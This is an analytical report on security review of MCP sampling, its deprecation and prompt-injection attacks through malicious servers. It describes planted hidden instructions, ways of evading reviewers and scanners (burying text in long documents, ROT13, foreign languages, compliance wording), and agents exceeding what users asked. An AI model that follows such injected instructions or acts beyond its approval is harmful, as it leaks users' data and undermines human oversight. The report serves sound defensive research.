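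Separate approval fails if the user has already approved the email tool for the whole session. It also can't control the tools in tool-enabled sampling, which run on the server.

The software that keeps permissions separate can contain errors. In late November 2026, GitHub fixed one in Copilot CLI, according to Releasebot. If a server had the same name as one of Copilot's built-in permission types, approving the server's tools could also approve built-in actions such as shell commands, which can change or delete files. The error concerned tools, not sampling, but per-server approval of sampling also relies on the host applying a permission only where the user intended. Software would have repeated the error every time the names matched, while a person reading each command might have noticed it.

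#### Logs

A log lets someone see what a server did with the model while nobody was watching. It can show patterns that a single request can't, such as a file summariser's prompts getting longer each week. A developer can also use it to improve the other checks.

To be useful, the log has to record the prompt as the model received it, including anything the host added or changed, and the response as the server received it. It should also identify the server, the model and the tool call that led to the request. Less detailed records can leave out essential information. Copilot CLI's timeline shows which actions it approved automatically, but the entries did not name the command, file path, web address or tool until a version that NewReleases' *npm @github/copilot 1.0.69-3* describes.

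Even a complete log of sampling doesn't show what the server did with the response. The log also holds a second copy of every lease and email that appeared in a prompt, which the host has to protect and eventually delete. And somebody has to read the log or set up software that raises alerts, which has the same problems as filters.

A log also can't undo what it records. If a user learns from the log on Monday that the file summariser received private emails on Friday, they can withdraw the server's approval and change any passwords the emails contained, but they can't get the emails back.

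## The case for removing sampling from the protocol

A host can avoid the problem of review by not offering sampling. In April 2026 a core maintainer of the protocol proposed retiring the feature for everyone. *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (Van Gent, 2026; SEP-2577) also covers two smaller features: roots, which a host uses to specify the folders a server should work in, and logging, which a server uses to send log messages to the host. The other maintainers accepted the proposal, and it took effect with the July 2026 revision.

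### The argument in SEP-2577

Van Gent's view is that the specification should stay small because every feature makes the protocol harder to learn and slower to change. A feature with few users and good alternatives is therefore a candidate for removal. At a meeting, core contributors had identified these three features as having the weakest adoption for their complexity. The proposal cites GitHub discussion 2536 as background.

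Van Gent gives four reasons for retiring sampling:

- Few clients support it, although it has been in the protocol since November 2024.
- It is hard to implement correctly, because a host needs human approval, a way of selecting models, security measures and, since November 2025, support for tool loops.
- A server can call a model provider directly, which gives its author full control over the model, the settings and streaming (receiving the text while the model is still generating it).
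- Sampling is the most security-sensitive of the three features, and removing it reduces the risk of prompt injection (hidden instructions) and data theft.

The review recommendation therefore adds to the work of implementing sampling, and it comes first in the list of what makes sampling complex. Van Gent writes that a correct implementation "requires" human approval, which is stricter than the specification's SHOULD. Only the version with two dialogs and a prompt editor takes much work to build, and some developers may have preferred to leave sampling out rather than offer it without them. The proposal gives no evidence of how often that happened. Tool loops can't explain much of the low adoption, since the maintainers added them less than five months before the proposal.

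Jaiswal (2026) makes a related argument in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a post for the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol. Jaiswal describes sampling as a reverse dependency, in which the server calls back into the host's model, and says this complicated trust boundaries and made servers harder to reason about. This seems right, because a host's developer normally has to consider how a server's output might affect the model, but with sampling must also consider how the server might use it.

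Making the protocol stateless, so that any copy of a server can handle any request, didn't require giving up sampling, though the timing could suggest that it did. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging*, notes that the stateless proposal appeared at the same time as the deprecation. Sampling in its old form fitted badly with a stateless design because it needed an open connection, but the maintainers fixed that separately. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the new route for sampling requests and the deprecation as separate changes.

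### What deprecation changes in practice

Model Context Protocol (2026) described the three deprecations as "annotation-only" when it announced the release candidate in May. The maintainers mark sampling as deprecated in the specification and the official libraries, but the message format does not change. New implementations should not add sampling, although Van Gent makes an exception for a host or server that needs it to work with existing software.

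Server code may still stop working, because the old sampling function relies on the callback that the July revision replaced. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, a manual page for the official Python library, explains that the function prints a warning and then returns an error on connections that use the new revision. The function still works on connections that use an earlier revision, and the same prompt still works on the new one if the server returns it inside an `InputRequiredResult`.

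The manuals also disagree on what authors should do instead. The TypeScript library's page tells them to call a provider with their own key, and Model Context Protocol adds that this changes only one line of the tool's code. The table in the Python manual tells them to return an `InputRequiredResult`. Under the Python advice, the server keeps using the host's model and the host can keep reviewing the prompts, but the server still depends on a deprecated feature.

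Removal has several conditions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| When does sampling become eligible for removal? | With the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 |
| Which revision would that be? | The one planned for September 2027, since the revision before it has a target date of 30 March 2027 |
| Is removal automatic? | No, the core maintainers decide while preparing a release and may wait longer |
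| Can it happen sooner? | Only for an active security risk that nobody can fix in place, and with at least 90 days' notice |
| Can the maintainers reverse the decision? | Yes, through a new proposal that explains what has changed |

The dates come from the Model Context Protocol's official registry (*Deprecated Features*) and its release plan. The other answers come from its deprecation policy, which differs from the May announcement on one point. Under the May announcement, removing any of the three features would have required a separate proposal. The final policy doesn't require one, so an author who waits for a public proposal before migrating could miss the decision.

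If sampling were removed from the specification, a host and a server that both support an older revision could still use it under that revision's rules. The developers would determine how long that lasts. Van Gent expected each revision to be supported for a year after its release, but the deprecation policy leaves the length of support open. A host's developer can also drop sampling at any time, because it has always been optional. Large hosts, including the Copilot runtime, still run it.

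### How many hosts support sampling

Van Gent bases the adoption claim on the official client table, Model Context Protocol's *Example Clients*. The copy of 25 May 2026 lists tools for all 113 clients and sampling for 17 of them (15%), including two marked as partial.

Several of the best-known hosts appear without sampling support: ChatGPT, Claude.ai, the Claude desktop app, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, Zed and both JetBrains assistants. The Claude products are significant because their maker, Anthropic, also introduced MCP. Anthropic gave Claude Code support for roots and elicitation but not for sampling.

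The 17 clients with sampling include VS Code, the coding agents Amp and goose, and the chat platform Glama. Others are libraries, such as mcp-use and fast-agent, or tools for testing servers, such as Postman. A library's sampling support reaches users only after a developer builds an application with the library.

The table is a rough measure, though. Volunteers maintain it, and it omits Visual Studio and Copilot CLI, both of which support sampling. It also counts VS Code the same as a hobby project. A count of users would probably show more support for sampling than the 15% figure, because Microsoft's editors are so widely used, but ChatGPT and Claude would count heavily against it. The maintainers can't settle this because, according to the Model Context Protocol policy, the project has no shared usage data and relies on what its library maintainers report.

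Low adoption also doesn't fully explain which features the maintainers chose to keep. They kept elicitation, though only 16 clients in the same table list it, one fewer than sampling. Elicitation is newer, and Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all support it. It is also simpler for a host, which has to show a form and return the answers. The complaint about sampling seems to be less that few hosts had it than that few were likely to add it, given the work it currently takes.

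In March 2026 a user asked for sampling on Cursor's forum in a post titled *MCP Sampling Support*. The user pointed out that VS Code already had the feature and that it would let a tool run prompts internally. One forum post is weak evidence of demand, but low adoption can hide demand, because server authors avoid a feature that most hosts lack, and host developers then see few servers that need it.

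A file summariser that depends entirely on sampling fails in the 96 of 113 listed clients that do not support it. A developer who wants the summariser to work everywhere needs a second way to reach a model, and sampling then becomes an extra path to write and test.

### What server authors lose

Server authors mainly object that the suggested replacement, using their own accounts with model providers, brings back the problem sampling was meant to solve. In slides for a talk on sampling, Vaz, an engineer at the software company SmartBear, calls this problem "API key sprawl". Every server needs its own credentials, billing and rate-limit management, and the work grows with each tool an author builds. The deprecated page of the Model Context Protocol specification still lists not needing server keys as an advantage of sampling, directly below the notice that authors should switch to provider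 accounts.

Vaz's second objection concerns human review. When a server has its own model account, it calls the model without telling users, who can't see, edit or reject what it sends. SEP-2577 doesn't address this. It concludes in its security section that deprecation introduces no new concerns, but that section covers only what happens inside the protocol.

Removing sampling costs some server developers more than others. A company that already pays for a model can add a provider call to its server in an afternoon. A volunteer who publishes a free server can't, because someone has to pay for each model call. *MCP 2026-07-28*, by the software firm noze, calls sampling the heaviest of the three deprecations and the least visible in the changelog.

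Two alternatives would have kept more of the feature. One was to move sampling into an optional extension. Van Gent rejects this because software must treat an extension as absent unless both sides have declared it, and fitting that rule into existing libraries across several revisions would be complex and error-prone. The other was to keep the original feature, with one prompt and one answer, without tool loops or added context. The proposal doesn't discuss this option, which would have removed much of the complexity and the most serious privacy risk.

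### The file-summary server with its own model account

If the file summariser's author follows the official advice, the result depends on whether the author or the user holds the account.

| | Sampling | Author's account | User's key, stored in the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the summary | User, through the host | Author, who may charge for it | User, on a separate bill |
| Who holds the key | Host | Author | User and server |
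| Which provider receives the lease | One the host uses | Author's choice | One the server supports |
| Who chooses the model | Host | Author | Author, unless the server has a setting |
| What the host can show | Prompt, answer and final result | Tool call and final result | Tool call and final result |
| What the user can refuse | The prompt or the answer | The tool call | The tool call |

An author's account works best for a remote server. If the summariser runs on the user's computer, the author can't safely ship a key inside it, since anyone who installs the program could extract and use the key. The author would have to send each lease through their own service. A file that previously went from the user's computer to the host's provider would now also pass through the author's organisation and perhaps a second model provider.

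If the server uses the user's own key, the lease can go to the model without passing through the author's service, but the user has more to manage. A subscription to a chat program often doesn't cover calls from other software, so the user may pay twice. Someone with five such servers has to store a key in five programs, several of them written by strangers. If the same key is in all five, a leak from one means replacing it everywhere.

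The choice of provider matters for confidential files. Suppose a law firm has an agreement with one provider about how long the provider keeps documents, and has configured its host to use only that provider. If the server uses sampling, the agreement covers the lease. If the server calls a model through its author's account instead, the firm has to find out which provider the server uses and on what terms, and the author can change both without telling the host. The `tools/call` message and its result have no required field for this information.

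This server could more simply return the text of the lease and let the host's main model write the summary in the conversation. That requires no additional account or provider, and the host can show everything. But the full lease, including any hidden instruction, then enters a conversation in which the model may have access to email and other tools. The design also works poorly for longer jobs, because a server that has to compare 47 flights or run a tool loop would fill the conversation with material the user never asked to see.

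### Whether removal reduces the risk

Van Gent is right that removing sampling prevents some attacks by a malicious server. The server can no longer run prompts on the user's account, spend the user's money that way, or get the user blamed for breaking a provider's rules. It also can't ask the host to add emails or other servers' data to a prompt. A host can prevent that last attack without removing sampling by never adding context, but removal also protects users whose hosts would have handled context badly.

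Removing sampling does very little about the hidden instruction in the lease. The server's new model reads the same lease and can follow the same instruction, and the summary still goes to the host's main model as the result of the tool call. The reviewer who could have spotted the instruction in the prompt now sees only the summary. If the server is honest but careless, the risk remains, and the host can no longer review or log the model call where it arises.

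How much protection users would lose if sampling were removed depends on how much review there was. Most listed clients did not support sampling, so their users lose nothing. Users of the Copilot runtime lose less than a reader of the specification would expect, because the runtime approves servers rather than individual prompts. Users of a host like Visual Studio do lose protection, since Microsoft's 2025 documentation describes a dialog for every request. So does any organisation that reads its sampling logs.

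Removing sampling has another drawback, which the proposal doesn't mention. A local server can exchange messages with the host without internet access, and sampling lets it use a model in the same way. According to the Model Context Protocol client table, VS Code can run local servers on macOS and Linux in a sandbox that restricts their access to files and the network. A file summariser that uses sampling could run there without network access, so even a malicious version would have no direct way to send the files it reads to a stranger.

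A summariser that calls a provider directly needs a network connection. The host could limit it to that provider's address, which is much safer than open access. But a malicious server could use the attacker's own key to upload the lease to the attacker's account with the same provider, and the sandbox would allow it because the address is approved.

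## Whether a reviewer would catch a harmful request

Per-request approval protects only users who can recognise a harmful prompt when the host shows it to them. No published study appears to have measured how often they can. The evidence on sampling attacks is mainly three demonstrations on one host and one set of automated tests, and neither reports showing anyone a review dialog. One can still work out what a reviewer would have seen in each case and whether refusing the request would have stopped the attack.

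### Three demonstrations on one coding assistant

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, connected a malicious server to a widely used coding assistant that supports sampling. The team withheld the product's name because other assistants might have the same weakness. The server was based on "everything", a demonstration server from Anthropic, and offered a tool for summarising code. When the user asked for a summary, the tool added an extra instruction to the prompt it sent to the host's model through sampling, then returned a genuine summary. The extra instruction was different in each demonstration.

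The first instruction was to write a fictional story as well as the summary. The model wrote both and the server received them, but the chat showed only the summary because the host condensed the tool's output before displaying it. The story appeared only in the server's raw console output, which most users have no reason to open. It added about 1,000 words to the usage on the user's account.

Anyone who read the whole request would have found a request for fiction in a prompt about code, and could have deleted it before the model ran. The story would also have been easy to notice when reviewing the response, and the reviewer could still have kept it from the server. Withholding the response matters if the attacker wants the text itself. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a poem generator that secretly has the user's model write advertisements for the attacker's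 product.

In the second demonstration, the server sent a prompt that made the model include a further instruction in its answer. The tool returned that answer, so the instruction entered the main conversation and the assistant kept following it. When the user asked how to improve the code, the assistant replied in pirate speak. Unit 42 shows the instruction in screenshots of the model's output but doesn't say whether the chat displayed it. If the host condensed this result too, the user probably saw nothing odd until the next answer.

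The pirate speak would have made it easy for a reviewer to notice that the prompt dictated part of the answer. An instruction to recommend a particular software package whenever the user asks for advice would be harder to spot, because it could pass for the server author's house style. When reviewing the response, the user could have deleted the instruction from the answer, but a malicious server writes the tool's final result after that review and can put the instruction back.

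The third instruction was for the model to use a file-writing tool, and the assistant saved its complete response to a file on the user's computer. The malicious server supplied the tool, although Unit 42 notes that another connected server could have supplied it. The user received the expected summary, which mentioned the file within its text, where the user was unlikely to notice it.

A summariser has no obvious need to write files, so someone reviewing the request would have had a good chance of catching this. Whether reviewing the response would have helped depends on when the model called the tool, which the article leaves unclear. If the call was part of the response to the sampling request, the reviewer would have seen it. If the assistant made the call after reading the tool's result, the reviewer could at most have seen the text that led to it. Unit 42 recommends that hosts require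 explicit approval before any tool runs, which would be a better check here.

All three instructions were therefore visible to someone who read the full prompt. But Unit 42 gives no success rates, and doesn't say how many attempts each attack took or whether the assistant asked the user to approve the sampling requests. It also notes that other hosts may show the full response or alert the user to hidden content. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work on one product, but give little evidence of how common or reliable they are. A story and pirate speak are conspicuous, presumably so that readers of the article could see that the attacks had worked, and an attacker who expected a reviewer would choose something less noticeable.

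### Which attacks need sampling

A malicious server can send text to the user's model without sampling, because it writes the result of every call to its tools and the host passes that result to the model.

| What the attacker wants | Through sampling | Through an ordinary tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Text written at the user's expense | The server receives the text directly, and the chat may never show it | The result asks the main model for the text, which the user is more likely to see and which reaches the server only through another tool call |
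| An instruction in the main conversation | The model writes it into its answer, and the server returns the answer | The server writes it into the result |
| Use of the user's tools | The model calls a tool, or its answer leads the main model to call one | The result tells the main model to call the tool |
| Data from other servers | The host adds the data to the prompt, if it supports this | The result tells the main model to fetch the data and pass it on |

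Only the hidden story among Unit 42's demonstrations depends much on sampling. The server could have planted the pirate instruction with one fewer step by writing it into the tool result. It could have put the request for the file there too, and a local server with access to the user's files could have written the file itself without using a model.

Attacks through tool results also work in practice. Zhao and colleagues built one malicious server for each of twelve kinds of attack and ran most of them on ten combinations of host and model, with 15 trials for each. The server that attacked through its tool's output succeeded in every trial, because the hosts passed the output to the model without filtering it. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, are now old.

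The same study lists "sampling abuse" as one form of attack through a tool's code, and the server for that category also succeeded every time. This result is probably not evidence about sampling, because the category covers several other attacks and the protocol's official client table does not list sampling support for two of the three hosts, Cursor and the Claude desktop app.

Newer models resist malicious instructions better, though very unevenly. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports July 2026 tests of 18 models, using eleven programming frameworks and one direct connection to a model provider. The researchers planted a secret file, connected a malicious server alongside a legitimate one, and recorded whether the model followed instructions to read the file or send it away. The instructions were mostly in tool descriptions, which reach the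 model much as tool results do, and some were in tool results.

The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of valid runs, from 0.4% with Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% with Amazon Nova Pro. The secret demonstrably reached the researchers' collection server in only 255 of the 2,113 successful runs. Most of the others counted as successes because the model made a harmful tool call. Even so, a user with one of the weaker models could refuse every suspicious sampling request and still lose data to the same server through an ordinary tool.

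Reviewing sampling requests therefore doesn't block this route. The host would also have to check tool results, or ask the user before the model takes a risky action. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported that a server can change its tools after approval, the reply about the official MCP libraries was that the protection is "host-side review of tool calls". This review also relies on a person or a policy in the host, but it happens just before a tool call runs.

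Reviewing sampling is more effective when the server is honest and the malicious instruction is in a document, such as the lease. The file summariser's developer doesn't want to restore an instruction that the user has deleted, so removing it from the prompt or the summary keeps it out of the main conversation unless the server also returns the lease itself.

### A measured success rate for sampling

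Maloyan and Namiot's *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026) appears to contain the only published success rate for attacks through sampling. Of the 847 attack scenarios they ran, 710 were adapted from InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two existing collections of tests for AI agents, and 137 were new tests of sampling and of attacks that spread from one server to another.

Attacks through sampling succeeded in 67.2% of tests, compared with 52.1% for attacks through manipulated tool results. The three models have all since been superseded:

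| Outcome | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 58.3% | 71.4% | 72.1% |
| Sensitive data left the system | 42.1% | 53.8% | 61.2% |
| Effect lasted into later sessions | 31.7% | 38.2% | 44.6% |

The 15-point gap between sampling and tool results could exist because models are more likely to follow text in a "user" turn. But the prompts may also have differed, since the sampling tests were new and many of the others were adaptations. The paper doesn't report how many of the 137 new scenarios used sampling, so the margin of error is unknown, and the small difference between GPT-4o and Llama could be due to chance.

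The paper's account of the protocol also has errors. Its example shows a server declaring sampling among its own capabilities, and it argues that a server that never declared sampling could use it later. Since the first revision of the Model Context Protocol, the client has declared support for sampling, so the server has no sampling capability to declare. The broader worry still holds, because a client that supports sampling receives whatever prompts the server sends.

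Maloyan and Namiot also examined the interfaces of Claude Desktop and the coding assistants Cursor and Continue, and reported that none of them visibly marks messages from sampling. Cursor's users were still asking for sampling support in March 2026, two months after the paper appeared, which suggests that Cursor didn't support it when the paper was written. A host that doesn't run sampling requests has no such messages to mark, so for Cursor, at least, the finding is not evidence of concealment.

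No human reviewer took part in the tests. Maloyan and Namiot write that their figures assume users carefully review requests to move data between servers. They acknowledge that people may click "Allow" out of habit, and leave user studies to future work. The 67.2% figure is therefore an estimate of how often a malicious prompt works once it reaches the model. Nobody knows what share of these prompts reviewers would stop. If the prompts they stopped were as likely to work as the rest, stopping half would lower the rate to about 34%, and stopping one in ten would lower it to about 60%.

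### What an origin label would add

Maloyan and Namiot object that a server can write a "user" turn in a sampling request and that the specification doesn't require hosts to distinguish that turn from the person's own words. They propose an extension, AttestMCP, that would label every sampling request with the server's identity. Each message would have a cryptographic signature, and an authority run by a company such as Anthropic or JetBrains would issue a certificate to confirm who the server is.

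A dialog can name the server without any change to the protocol, but a certificate would add some assurance about that name. It could confirm that the file summariser belongs to the owner of a particular web domain or package-registry account. This would help against servers with lookalike names. Such names were the most common route to users that Maloyan and Namiot identified in a survey of 127 installation guides.

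The label could also correct the dialog's misleading use of the word "user". A note beside each "user" turn, such as "Written by File Summariser, not by you", would make clear who wrote it. If the label were compulsory, hosts whose developers had not thought of it would have to include it too.

A label naming the server that sent a request wouldn't tell the reviewer whether the words are harmful. In Unit 42's demonstrations, the label would have correctly named the code summariser that the user had chosen to run. The label also covers the whole request, so an instruction hidden in a document, such as a lease, would have the same label as the server's own text. A more detailed label could mark the origin of each passage, but the host usually has to rely on the server for that information, and a malicious server can provide false information.

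According to the paper, AttestMCP reduced the success rate of sampling attacks from 67.2% to 11.3%. This reduction can't be attributed to the labels alone, because the extension also includes signatures, certificates and limits on data moving between servers, and Maloyan and Namiot didn't test the labels separately. They also didn't test the extension against attackers who try to get around it, and they accept that a properly certified server can still send malicious content.

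The results for the extension are also hard to reconcile. By default, AttestMCP asks the user before data moves between servers, and one table lists a 31.7% success rate for cross-server attacks under that setting. A later table lists 8.7% for AttestMCP, which is the first table's attack success rate when all such movement is blocked. The large reductions may therefore come from a stricter setting than the one the paper recommends.

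### What careful reading can and cannot reveal

Leaving aside how repeated prompts affect attention, a reviewer who reads everything carefully should recognise a harmful instruction that is short, in plain language and unrelated to the task, provided that the dialog shows it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, describes a dialog that cuts off a long file name just before the harmful part, and recommends showing the full text.

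Hosts don't always show users everything that an ordinary tool call sends. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a test of seven MCP clients. In Cursor, the model read two sensitive files and passed their contents to a tool in a hidden parameter, while the user saw only a request to add numbers. If a sampling dialog hid part of a request in the same way, even a careful reviewer would miss any harmful content in that part.

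Even when the dialog shows the whole prompt, a reviewer can miss a harmful instruction if the prompt is long. Unit 42 put its instruction for the story at the end of the prompt, where a reader might look, but an attacker could put it anywhere in a long contract or source file. The user would then have to find one sentence among thousands, all of which the model processes. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks that buried the instruction in a long context succeeded in 24.2% of valid runs, about the same as the overall rate, so the extra text did little to protect the models, though a reviewer would have had much more to read.

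The user cannot see instructions written in invisible characters when reviewing a prompt, so the host has to remove or reveal these characters. Unit 42 recommends scanning requests for them. This kind of attack failed in all 209 valid runs in Shaikh and Montaruli's study, so the danger may be smaller than it seems. However, those runs used tool descriptions rather than sampling requests, and the attack might succeed with a different model or a better-written prompt.

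A reviewer sees encoded instructions as a string of meaningless letters, which looks suspicious in a lease but normal in many code files. Instructions in a foreign language cause a similar problem and seem to work much better for attackers. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented data theft as a compliance requirement succeeded in 66.0% of Shaikh and Montaruli's runs. A user who can't read the language could ask for a translation, though a translating model would also read the hidden instruction.

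The compliance wording makes the request hard to judge even in the reviewer's own language. A hidden instruction can make the transfer sound routine, and an employee may not know whether their company really keeps copies of contracts for an audit. To refuse the transfer, they would need to know the company's rules as well as understand the prompt.

Software has trouble with some of the same text. Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner for tool descriptions that looked for instruction-like wording, encoded content and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they legitimately mentioned another tool. It missed policy statements and instructions in other languages. Its check for encoded content caught nothing because the attacks used ROT13, a simple letter substitution, and the check looked for other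 encodings. A scanner and a human reader together should catch more than either alone, but neither is reliable against fluent text with a plausible purpose.

Some requests are harmful only in combination. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) describes attacks in which every tool is legitimate and the damage comes from chaining them. Sampling requests can be combined in a similar way. The file summariser could first ask the model to list the names, addresses and payment details in a lease, and later ask for a polite letter about overdue rent in the landlord's style. Each request is reasonable for a tool that handles leases. With both answers, the server's operator could send the tenant a convincing demand for payment to the wrong account.

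A reviewer who sees the requests a week apart would probably approve both. The second prompt doesn't need to contain anything from the first, because the server can keep the payment details itself. A log showing the server's earlier requests beside the new one would help somewhat, but the reviewer would still have to work out that the requests could be used together for fraud.

The user also can't tell from reading the prompt what the server will do with the answer. An honest summarising server and one that sells its users' documents could send the same prompt. The user can refuse to share the document, but has to decide based on what they know about the server.

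People may not be good at judging servers either. *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) concludes from its own tests that users are likely to install malicious MCP servers. This weakens the argument that per-server approval gives users an easier decision. A server's publisher may be easier to check than a 3,000-line prompt, but that helps only if users check it.

### Newer tests and real incidents

No newer test appears to have measured sampling attacks on the models of late 2026, with or without a human reviewer. Shaikh and Montaruli sort attacks on MCP into 25 classes, none of which is sampling. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) calls human approval "the primary (and often single) line of defense" for MCP agents, but the survey analyses resources, prompts and tools. An undated personal page, *Malicious MCP Server*, describes another attack in which a remote server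 sends malicious sampling requests to a model with access to powerful tools. The page shows that others have had the same idea as Unit 42, but it provides no evidence of how often the attack works.

There also appears to be no public report of a real attack through sampling. The incidents in *MCPThreatHive* took other routes. In 2025, crafted content in a GitHub repository could make an assistant disclose private data through GitHub's MCP server. This closely resembles the lease example, since a legitimate server read a stranger's text, but the instruction didn't need sampling to reach the model. In another case, a flaw in mcp-remote, a program for connecting to remote servers, allowed a malicious server to run commands on the user's computer. Reviewing prompts would not have addressed that flaw.

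The lack of reported incidents is only weak reassurance. Few hosts support sampling, so attackers have had little reason to use it when they can reach many more users through tool results. An attack could also go unnoticed, as in Unit 42's first demonstration, where the user received a correct summary and had no reason to report a problem.

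## Whether people can keep reviewing at the rate agents ask

A user who could recognise a harmful prompt may still approve it if it is the fortieth prompt of the day. How often this happens depends on how many approvals the host requests and how people respond to frequent requests.

### Counting the approvals

Full review takes two approvals per model call. The weather example in the Model Context Protocol specification therefore takes four, and a tool loop with ten model calls takes twenty, or twenty-one if the host also asks before running the tool that started the loop. Summarising forty leases, with one model call each, takes eighty approvals, or 120 if the host also confirms each use of the summarising tool.

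The amount of reading grows faster than the number of approvals, because the server resends the whole exchange in every round. If the first request is one page long and each round adds a page, someone who reads ten requests in full reads 55 pages, 45 of which they have already seen.

Some approvals cover the same content. In a tool loop, the model's response in one round comes back as part of the next request, so a person who reviews only the requests eventually sees everything except the final answer. In a loop of ten rounds, reviewing the ten requests and the final answer would take eleven approvals instead of twenty. The drawback is that the reviewer sees each earlier response only after the server has received it and run the tools the model asked for, when it is too late to stop either.

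### How people answer permission prompts

The closest published figures come from coding agents that ask before they run a command or edit a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%.

Many users also reduce the number of prompts they see. According to the August 2026 article, 62% had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The Decoder, a news site, reported that in another Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users did so more often. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have switched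 from approving each step to watching the agent's work.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools, the category that most resembles MCP servers. The overall share was nearly as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

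Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review more closely either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they hear of and how many actions they approve. The answers are self-reported, and the sample wasn't designed to represent developers in general.

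*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests some reasons why people stop reading prompts. It analyses 290 reports of problems, of which 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved prompts with too little information for the user. Some users turned approval off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. These reports can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong, since people rarely report sessions where nothing went wrong.

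### Why a high approval rate proves little

Most of what a coding agent does is probably harmless, so a careful user should approve most of it. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A user who catches all ten and refuses nothing else approves 99%. A user who reads nothing and refuses 30 requests at random has a lower approval rate, 97%, but will most likely miss all ten.

Anthropic supports its reading of the 97% figure by noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. The company takes this as a sign that people review plans more carefully. That may be right, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A developer can reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, but they are unlikely to have such a preference about a command that runs the tests.

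To find out whether review works, a researcher has to plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and measure how often people refuse each kind. Both rates are necessary because someone who refuses everything stops every attack but also blocks every harmless request. Anthropic published both rates for an early version of its classifier, a model that decides whether an action may run. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

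A test of sampling would also have to count edits, since a reviewer who deletes the hidden instruction from the lease and approves the rest has caught the attack. The planted requests should be rare, because a person who has just found one will probably read the next few more carefully than usual.

### Two experiments with planted requests

A study in Anthropic's August 2026 article comes close to half of this test. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment, and in each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

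The testers also refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to just 89.6%.

The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop, because people who click quickly may also get through the most prompts, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. Anthropic also used the study to justify a change to its own product, and doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work.

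Software developer Simon Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is the better option, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He worries less about an agent's accidents than about instructions someone has hidden in what it reads, which are also the main worry with sampling.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants who did not work in software supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was travelling. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

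The 59.6% block rate slightly understates how well the 34 participants reviewed the actions. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome, and 30 participants allowed it. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68%.

This is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, probably because Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, had reason to stay alert since more than a third of the actions warranted refusal, and read plain-language descriptions rather than commands. Yan's participants still let through about a third of the actions that nobody had asked for.

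### From short prompts to long ones

Neither experiment included a sampling request, and nor did the surveys, so applying their figures to sampling takes some guesswork.

Sampling requests differ from the decisions in Yan's study mainly in length. Participants in the study's every-action group spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. That is long enough to decide whether an agent should buy a $25 airport lounge pass, but at an ordinary reading speed it only covers about thirty words of a lease. A user who kept up that pace with sampling requests would judge them by the server's name and perhaps the first line.

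Older research on security warnings supports the same conclusion. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, summarise studies in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it (habituation) and responded differently depending on its design. Studies of Android permissions found that users paid them limited attention and often didn't understand them. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people also monitor automated systems less closely when they are busy with something else, as the user of a coding agent usually is.

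The text in a sampling dialog changes with each request, while the text in a browser warning is nearly the same every time. The changing text might keep people reading, or they might get used to the dialog anyway because its window and buttons look the same. But a browser warning signals that something may be wrong, whereas a sampling dialog mostly shows ordinary requests and does not mark the harmful ones. People would probably do worse with long sampling prompts than with the short prompts in these experiments, but how much worse has not been tested.

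### Session approval and allow-all modes

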